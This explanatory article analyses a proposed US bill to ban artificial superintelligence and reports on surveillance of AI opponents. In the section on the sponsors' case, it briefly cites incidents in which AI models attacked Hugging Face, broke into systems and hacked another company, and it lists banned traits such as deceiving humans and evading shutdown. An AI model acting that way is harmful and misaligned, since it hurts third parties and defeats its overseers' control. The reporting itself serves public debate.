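The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary Sanders and Casar put out in early September, defined it as AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, so a system that only equalled people would no longer qualify on this basis. Under both versions, a system also counts if it is capable enough to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government, even if people outperform it at most other things.

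The ban also covers systems that aren't superintelligent yet. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics, according to Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, adds evading shutdown commands. Using such a system only inside a company would still count as deploying it.

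Other advanced models, generally those trained with at least 10^25 operations, would come under a temporary pause. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. It is a tenth of the figure in the Diffusion Rule, so the pause would cover the leading models now on sale. During the pause, companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy any they hadn't already released. Read literally, these restrictions would also stop a company from retraining a released model to resist a newly discovered jailbreak, and the department it would ask for an exception might not exist yet.

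The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules. This would let a President who disliked the department prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. It would also give a President who disliked the pause a reason to rush the rules.

After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before releasing it. The department could inspect models and order companies to disconnect a dangerous one from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

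### Penalties, and the comparison with nuclear weapons

The penalty depends partly on a person's job. According to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026), certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break the law could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. HK01 reports that employees who aren't decision-makers would instead face a ten-year ban from the industry.

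A company could lose its authorisation to operate, and the government could seize intellectual property and other assets connected to the violation. Companies could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), this means forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business.

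Under American criminal law, a person is generally reckless if they know about a serious risk and disregard it without good reason. Prosecutors therefore wouldn't have to prove that an executive wanted to build superintelligence, or even that she was sure her model had a forbidden capability.

The sponsors say the prison term is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* went further and put it "on a par" with the sentence for designing a rogue nuclear weapon. Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, anyone who knowingly takes part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon without authority has, since 2004, faced at least 25 years in prison, and possibly life. The AI bill's maximum is 20 years, five years below that minimum. It does match the maximum under a separate statute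 for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme.

For a company that trains a model without permission, a closer comparison is running an unlicensed nuclear reactor. The Atomic Energy Act punishes doing this wilfully with up to ten years in prison, unless the person meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country. The AI bill sets a harsher penalty and requires only recklessness, while the nuclear offences require knowledge or wilfulness.

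Under the bill, nobody could get a licence to build superintelligence. That is stricter than the rules for enriched uranium, which companies can get a licence to handle. Gizmodo understated the ban when it wrote that the bill would make superintelligence as legally taboo as enriched uranium.

### A chief executive, a junior engineer and an academic

Suppose the bill has become law, and tests show that a company's newest model can do most of the work of its AI researchers. The chief executive reads the results and lets her staff keep using the model. She could go to prison for up to 20 years, because she makes the decisions and knows about the capability, and internal use counts as deployment. The Constitution would stop Congress from punishing her for training the model before the law took effect, but not for keeping it afterwards.

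An executive whose tests revealed dangerous capabilities in a model might be able to avoid prosecution by reporting it, since the department could supervise the removal of those capabilities. But prosecutors would find it harder to convict an executive who had never ordered the tests. If the department didn't do its own testing, the law could reward companies for knowing as little as possible about their models.

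A junior engineer who wrote some of the training code would probably face the ten-year ban instead of prison. Export law is harsher, since she could go to prison for 20 years for deliberately giving a foreign colleague access to a controlled model. The ban could still end her career in AI, and if she were on a work visa, she might have to leave the country. The penalty also depends on whether someone counts as an engineer or a manager, which could be unclear for a team leader who decides when to start a training run. If the engineer quit and continued the project alone, she could be imprisoned as an unaffiliated individual.

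An academic who publishes a more efficient way to train models seems to be in the safest position. The bill bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying precursor systems, and writing a paper is none of these. A company might use her method to build something illegal, but she wouldn't have built it. Nuclear law is much stricter, since a physicist can commit a crime by sharing Restricted Data that she worked out herself. If the academic also posted the weights of a model with a forbidden capability, she would already have possessed it and would probably be deploying it.

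The researcher's experiments could carry more legal risk than her paper. The threshold of 10^25 operations applies to the pause, but the ban on precursors, as Reason describes it, applies to any system that displays one of the traits. Safety researchers sometimes train small models to deceive people so they can learn how to detect deception. Read literally, the bill could make this research a crime, even though the models are far too weak to endanger anyone. Congress could fix this by exempting legitimate research, as the biological weapons law does.

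### The sponsors' case

Sanders said in the press release that AI is "an existential threat to humanity" and "must be treated as such". This is almost a textbook securitising move, with humanity as the thing at risk. However, he and Casar are asking Congress to pass a statute that the public can read and debate, whereas the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June with a letter it didn't publish.

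Their evidence comes mainly from this summer's incidents. Sanders's office cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, three break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models, and a Meta model that hacked another company after a mistake in a test gave it internet access. None of these systems was superintelligent, but the companies failed to contain them. Sanders thinks it would be irresponsible to let companies build more capable systems when their leaders admit they are losing control of the current ones.

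Casar argues that the government shouldn't leave safety to voluntary commitments based on each company's tolerance for risk, which he says "is not how this works in any other industry". When reporters raised the charge of alarmism, Sanders replied that he would rather be called an alarmist than be "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

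Some of the people whose work the bill would restrict support it. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Another supporter, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said that an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path, though he was speaking only for himself. A few signatures don't show what most AI staff think, but these two are unlikely to be supporting the bill to protect their careers.

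The best argument for punishing development before anyone gets hurt is that, if a superintelligent system could disempower humanity, a court could do nothing useful afterwards. The argument resembles Judge Warren's reasoning about the hydrogen bomb article and has the same weakness, so the sponsors still have to show that the forbidden capabilities make the disaster reasonably likely.

### Would it ban today's AI?

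Schlangen's main objection is that AI already in use has some of the forbidden characteristics. He notes that the sponsors' own press release describes current models as able to get around restrictions to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true, frontier companies would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect. He also cites the evaluator METR, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI used in research and development. Whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but he notes that "automate" needs no such qualifier.

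The objection is about the list of precursors, not the definition of superintelligence, which today's models may well not meet. The sponsors may see this as an advantage. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". He also said it wouldn't pause all AI systems, and Tom's Guide doesn't think it would automatically ban every existing chatbot. These statements are consistent if the bill bans the best chatbots and spares weaker ones. If that is what the sponsors want, they should say so and give companies a set period to remove the forbidden capabilities or shut the models down.

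Open-weight models make the problem worse. In Anthropic's tests after the June order, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could write the same exploit that had alarmed officials. If a model with that ability counts as a precursor, anyone who has downloaded one could possess an illegal system. The recklessness requirement would protect people who didn't know what the model could do, but probably not a security researcher who had tested it.

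The wording is also vague. According to Schlangen, the bill mentions recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, only once and never defines it. The phrase "could lead to" is even vaguer, because almost any advance in AI could lead to superintelligence eventually. American courts strike down criminal laws that give ordinary people too little notice of what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), for example, the Supreme Court threw out a longer sentence for crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury, largely because judges had to apply that test to an imagined typical crime. A jury in an AI case would have a real system to examine and six listed characteristics to look for. But other characteristics can count too, which makes the bill harder to defend.

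The First Amendment is probably a smaller obstacle. The bill mostly targets what systems can do, which would help the government under the reasoning in *Corley*. The strongest challenge would come from a researcher facing prosecution for publishing code or weights.

Another objection is that an American ban wouldn't stop China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. The bill would require the government to seek such agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad, but the American pause would apply whether or not other countries joined. Supporters of a ban are also working outside the United States. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a speech for a British ban that described superintelligent AI as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The campaign group ControlAI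 says it is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and shares the sponsors' worries about superintelligence, praised Sanders and Casar for taking it seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

### Existing law and milder proposals

Prosecutors can already act against AI companies in some cases. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that the Justice Department could use existing fraud, securities and computer-crime laws by arguing that a company recklessly or knowingly let its AI system commit the crime. *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, points out that the federal hacking law punishes intentional or knowing access, so a company whose agents break into another firm can say it didn't know they would. The article calls on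 Congress to close this gap, and notes that California already stops defendants in civil cases from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

Another opinion article, *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them* in Common Dreams, argues for prosecutions rather than a new regulator, partly on the grounds that the Trump administration can't be trusted to run one. It predicts that state prosecutors would act if, say, an AI system hacked a city's traffic lights and people died in the crashes. Relying on prosecutions would leave companies free to build what they like, and engineers wouldn't have to guess whether their models had acquired a forbidden trait. But it would do little about a disaster so large that nobody could compensate the victims.

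Anthropic has proposed its own bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that independent evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department if a model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The department would then take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. Anthropic did not get such a hearing in June. The bill would also prevent every other federal agency from ordering a company to halt a release, which would benefit Anthropic, given its dealings with the Pentagon over the past year.

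*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a paper from November 2026, borrows hazard levels from pathogen rules and resident examiners from nuclear rules. Biologists already work at one of four biosafety levels. A harmless teaching strain needs little more than an ordinary bench, while Ebola needs sealed suits and a laboratory with its own filtered air. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors permanently at American nuclear power plants, so they can see problems without waiting for the operator to report them.

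In an AI company, rules like these could let engineers keep working on a dangerous model as long as they took the precautions for its level. An engineer who was unsure about her project could ask the on-site examiner, whereas under the Sanders–Casar bill she might have to ask a criminal lawyer. But this approach requires effective precautions. A level-four laboratory can contain Ebola, but nobody has shown how to contain a superintelligence, so the sponsors could fairly argue that the highest AI hazard level should be a ban.

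### The next Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the House bill's original sponsors, called for the party to put a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda "on day 1". The House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and neither has become law. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to introduce them again.

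Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republican votes. He thinks an AI bill could get them, since Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn also want Congress to act.

Overriding a presidential veto would be much harder, since it takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and perhaps 40 Republican representatives. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in". Wiblin therefore expects more from bipartisan measures, such as making companies protect their model weights from theft, and from hearings where company staff have to answer under oath.

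Casar seems to have adjusted to this. In an interview released on 11 November, he suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win some Republican support. A narrower bill would avoid the fight over a new department, but it would depend even more on a definition of recursive self-improvement, which the full bill lacks.

A serious AI disaster could change the votes quickly. Wiblin thinks it would probably take something at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack to change Trump's mind or produce a majority that could override him. He expects the slogan would then be "ban superintelligence", and he wants people to draft good legislation now, while they have time. Otherwise, legislators in a hurry might pass the existing bill, with its ten-year bans for engineers and undefined terms.

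## Terrorism monitoring of people who oppose AI

American counterterrorism units have been writing reports about people who oppose AI. In May 2026 WIRED described more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*. Fusion centres are offices where local, state and federal agencies pool intelligence. They spread across the country after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and there are now about 80.

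### A phrase from police bulletins

Some of the documents warn about "anti-technology extremists". Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* quotes a New York intelligence and counterterrorism bureau, which predicted that the chaos AI may cause over the next five years could fuel "large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". A fusion centre in western Pennsylvania listed environmental extremists, along with criminal groups and foreign governments, as threats to data centres.

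"Anti-tech violent extremism" seems to be a phrase used in bulletins, not a formal category. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *US law enforcement has one domestic target in sight*, it doesn't appear in any earlier public guide from the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security. The two agencies sort domestic terrorism threats by motive into five categories: race or ethnicity, hostility to government, animal rights or the environment, abortion, and all other threats. They could already place an attack on a data centre in the environmental category or the last one.

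The phrase "anti-tech extremism" has no legal force. Prosecutors can't charge anyone with it, and no US statute lets officials list a purely domestic group as a terrorist organisation. But a new label can change what officers look for and which reports analysts group together.

The agencies' umbrella term, "domestic violent extremist", means someone who pursues political or social goals through unlawful force or violence. Strong opinions alone aren't supposed to qualify. *Stop the Machines* (2025), Mauro Lubrano's first book-length academic study of anti-technology extremism, also concentrates on movements with a record of violence: insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. Its cases include parcel bombs and the shooting of a nuclear executive in the legs. A homeowner worried about her electricity bill doesn't belong in the same category as these groups, though she might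 well attend the same protest as one of their members.

Attack of the Fanboy connects the new phrase with NSPM-7, a memorandum on political violence that President Trump signed in September 2025. The site writes that the memorandum tells the Justice Department to focus on people with anti-American, anti-Christian or anti-capitalist beliefs. The memorandum is worded slightly more carefully. It calls these beliefs common threads in violent conduct. It doesn't mention AI, but an analyst who reads it could easily conclude that an anti-capitalist complaint about data centres deserves further scrutiny.

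### The attacks and threats

The police have some reason to worry. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after a warning that someone once associated with Stop AI, a protest group, wanted to hurt employees. Stop AI said it was committed to non-violence.

On 6 April 2026 somebody fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Gibson had backed a data-centre project in his district less than a week earlier.

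Four days later, police say, Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set a gate on fire. Moreno-Gama was a 20-year-old community college student from Texas who worked part-time at a pizzeria. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, smashed glass doors with a chair and told security he wanted to burn the building down and kill anyone inside, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged with attempted murder*. Police found kerosene and a document about humanity's "impending extinction". Investigators also reported finding a list of names and home addresses of AI executives, board members and investors.

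California charged him with attempted murder, attempted arson and other offences that carry between 19 years and life in prison, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). Federal prosecutors added a firearms charge with a maximum of ten years and an explosives charge with a maximum of 20. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said that he was in a mental health crisis, did not want to harm anyone and had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI. She also accused prosecutors of trying to win Altman's favour. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

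US Attorney Craig Missakian said the government would prosecute the case as domestic terrorism. Neither federal charge has "terrorism" in its name. The explosives offence can count as a federal crime of terrorism only if it was aimed at a government, and the defendant's alleged targets were a businessman and a company.

Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two more people over a shot allegedly fired towards Altman's home. Police held them on suspicion of negligent discharge of a gun, an offence that doesn't require an intent to hit anybody. Counting this as an anti-AI attack would be a mistake without more evidence.

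Older campaigns give the police a reason to take a few incidents seriously. Theodore Kaczynski, who blamed modern technology for destroying human freedom, posted or planted 16 bombs over 17 years. He killed three people and injured 23, and his targets included computer scientists. Animal-rights extremists drove some researchers out of their field with threats and incendiary devices. In 2020 people who falsely believed that 5G spread Covid-19 attacked about 90 phone masts in Britain. Some complaints about AI are true, so they could persuade more people than the 5G claim did.

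Research on political violence suggests that a grievance becomes more dangerous when people can name somebody to blame and think they have no legitimate way to stop the harm. AI companies have famous chief executives who are easy to blame. If the executives hire more guards, an attacker may choose someone easier to reach, such as a university researcher or a local politician. Gibson's home would have been a far easier target than Altman's.

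This is a good reason to investigate threats, protect the people on Moreno-Gama's alleged list and watch for anyone who buys explosives, but a much weaker reason to watch people because they oppose AI. Tom's Hardware reports that seven in ten Americans don't want an AI data centre near their homes, which would be more than 180 million adults. Even if a hundred of them were planning attacks, knowing who opposes data centres would be almost useless for finding those hundred.

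### The Philadelphia bulletin

The most detailed public example is a bulletin that the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department, sent to other police agencies in December 2025. The Intercept published it in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026). About three of the bulletin's 13 pages deal with threats to data centres.

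The bulletin says that domestic violent extremists are "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres and will probably escalate. The evidence for this is thin. The analysts used news articles, a journal article and Department of Homeland Security reports based on public sources. They had "medium confidence" in their assessment and admitted that they had no specific information about plans to attack data centres near Philadelphia.

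Some of the posts the analysts collected, from a local anti-capitalist blog and other sites, discussed sabotage, including burning down data centres or taking explosives to them. Police who ignored such posts could reasonably be criticised if a fire followed. But the analysts also included a Facebook meme and references to the war against thinking machines in the science fiction novel *Dune*. Sledge and Biddle report that the analysts also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. The First Amendment protects peaceful assembly as well as speech, so on this approach an officer could treat a noisy but lawful protest as a warning sign of terrorism.

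A police spokesman, Eric Gripp, responded that such assessments provide "situational awareness" and don't characterise protected speech as criminal. He wouldn't say whether the monitoring was continuing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could be targeted* (2026). The newspaper couldn't independently verify the assessment, though Gripp didn't dispute its authenticity. Paul Hetznecker, a Philadelphia civil rights lawyer, told the newspaper that the assessment was "just another effort by law enforcement to demonize community opposition".

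In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor, Ed Rendell, apologised after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

### How a suspicious-activity report works

A bulletin describes a general threat. A suspicious-activity report is about a particular event and often a particular person. (Banks file reports with the same name about possible money laundering, under different rules.)

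Suppose a woman who opposes a data centre in northern Virginia photographs it from a public road for her neighbours. A guard calls the police, and an officer writes down her description and number plate. An analyst at northern Virginia's fusion centre compares the report with a federal list of behaviours that sometimes precede an attack. The list includes photography and observation, although the federal standard requires analysts to look for further facts that make such innocent behaviour suspicious. Attack of the Fanboy reports that the centre flagged photography and observation, along with any "implied threat".

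If the analyst decides that her behaviour is "reasonably indicative" of preparation for terrorism or another crime, the centre can share the report nationally. The FBI may then open an assessment, its lowest level of inquiry. Agents can open one without evidence of a crime, and can then search databases, interview people who know her and watch her in public. Usually nothing more happens. But the report can stay on file for years, and she may never learn that it exists or get a chance to correct it.

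"Reasonably indicative" is a lower standard than the reasonable suspicion that police need to stop someone in the street. The photographer James Prigoff's experience shows how low it can be. In 2004 guards stopped him from photographing a brightly painted gas tank near Boston, and a counterterrorism agent later came to his home in California. Prigoff and four other men sued over the standard, but the Ninth Circuit upheld it in 2019.

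Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, called the reports "incredibly unreliable" in remarks to WIRED reprinted by Tom's Hardware. He said they often describe vague or innocent behaviour and that officers can see in them what they want to see. A Senate subcommittee reviewed 13 months of fusion centres' terrorism reporting to the Department of Homeland Security and said in 2012 that it had found no report that uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt a plot. The department disputed the findings, and the review is now old.

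Supporters of this reporting can reply that a single report isn't meant to prove anything. Attackers often look over a site first. In 2013 gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a California substation, and the crime remains unsolved. Several reports of the same stranger at the same fence might have been useful. This argument justifies reporting behaviour near a site, but not collecting people's opinions about AI, which an analyst can find in almost any quantity.

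Monitoring could also make violence more likely. The political scientist Dieter Rucht compared how governments treated anti-nuclear movements and found that governments that talked to opponents early and made concessions mostly avoided the worst escalation. In France, police killed a protester and injured more than a hundred other people at a 1977 demonstration, and parts of the movement became more radical. A police file is much milder than that, but learning that the police have been reading her posts won't reassure someone who already thinks nobody will listen to her.

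### Foreign agents and critical infrastructure

Klippenstein (2026) reports in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* that the Justice Department also warned citizens and noncitizens in a September notice that they must notify the government if they further a foreign power's goals through public activity, including demonstrations. Two days before the notice, President Trump began a series of posts that blamed opposition to AI on a Chinese conspiracy.

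Klippenstein concludes that the notice was aimed at AI's critics. The timing makes this plausible, but the notice doesn't identify any particular protests. The main foreign-agent laws apply only to people who act at a foreign power's request or under its direction or control. A Pennsylvanian who opposes a data centre doesn't have to register as a foreign agent just because the Chinese government would welcome her opposition. But if she read the notice without legal advice, she might still decide not to protest.

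A proposal to make AI a critical infrastructure sector, like dams and nuclear plants, could lead to more monitoring of people who oppose AI. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, writes that industry groups have pushed for this for months, and that it would let AI companies and federal police exchange more information about US citizens. His unnamed sources say the main effect would be more surveillance of critics. He cites an August report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which argued that AI needs its own category because so many other critical sectors now depend on it. That group usually campaigns for stricter AI rules, so its support is poor evidence that the purpose is to spy on dissenters. A law could protect data centres from sabotage and still forbid companies from passing on the names of people who merely criticise them.

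### People who warn about AI from inside the field

AI safety researchers have a particular reason to follow this monitoring, because they use language at work similar to that in Moreno-Gama's document. Sanders and some of the laboratory staff who support his bill also describe the danger in similar terms. An analyst searching for talk of extinction would find a senator, several Turing Award winners and a large part of the staff of the AI companies the search was meant to protect.

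The New York report comes closest to this group. According to Attack of the Fanboy, the bureau was watching people with "paranoid views regarding AI" and named followers of Ziz LaSota as a possible source of inspiration for others. LaSota came from the Bay Area's rationalist community, where many people worry about AI risk. Authorities have linked LaSota's associates to several killings, including that of a Border Patrol agent in Vermont in January 2025. The police have good reason to be interested in those associates, but none of the killings was an attack on an AI company, and most rationalists have no connection to them.

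The documented effects on safety campaigners are small so far. After the attack on Altman's home, PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, told the authorities that Moreno-Gama wasn't a member but had posted on its Discord forum two years earlier, according to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026). PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, another group critical of AI companies, condemned the violence. Altman wrote that fear about AI was justified and that he welcomed good-faith criticism.

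The Miami Herald, citing WIRED, reports that officials in at least six states have removed or arrested opponents of data centres who spoke at hearings. One person was arrested after speaking a few seconds past the time limit. These were ordinary disputes about order at meetings, and no public evidence connects them with the intelligence bulletins.

There is also no public evidence that the FBI or a fusion centre has investigated an AI researcher or laboratory employee for warning about the technology. Terrorism researchers have begun to discuss disillusioned AI developers as a possible insider threat, reasoning that someone who expects a catastrophe and has given up on regulators might turn to sabotage, but they have no case of this happening. The safety researchers known to have lost faith in their employers have resigned, and some have publicly explained why.
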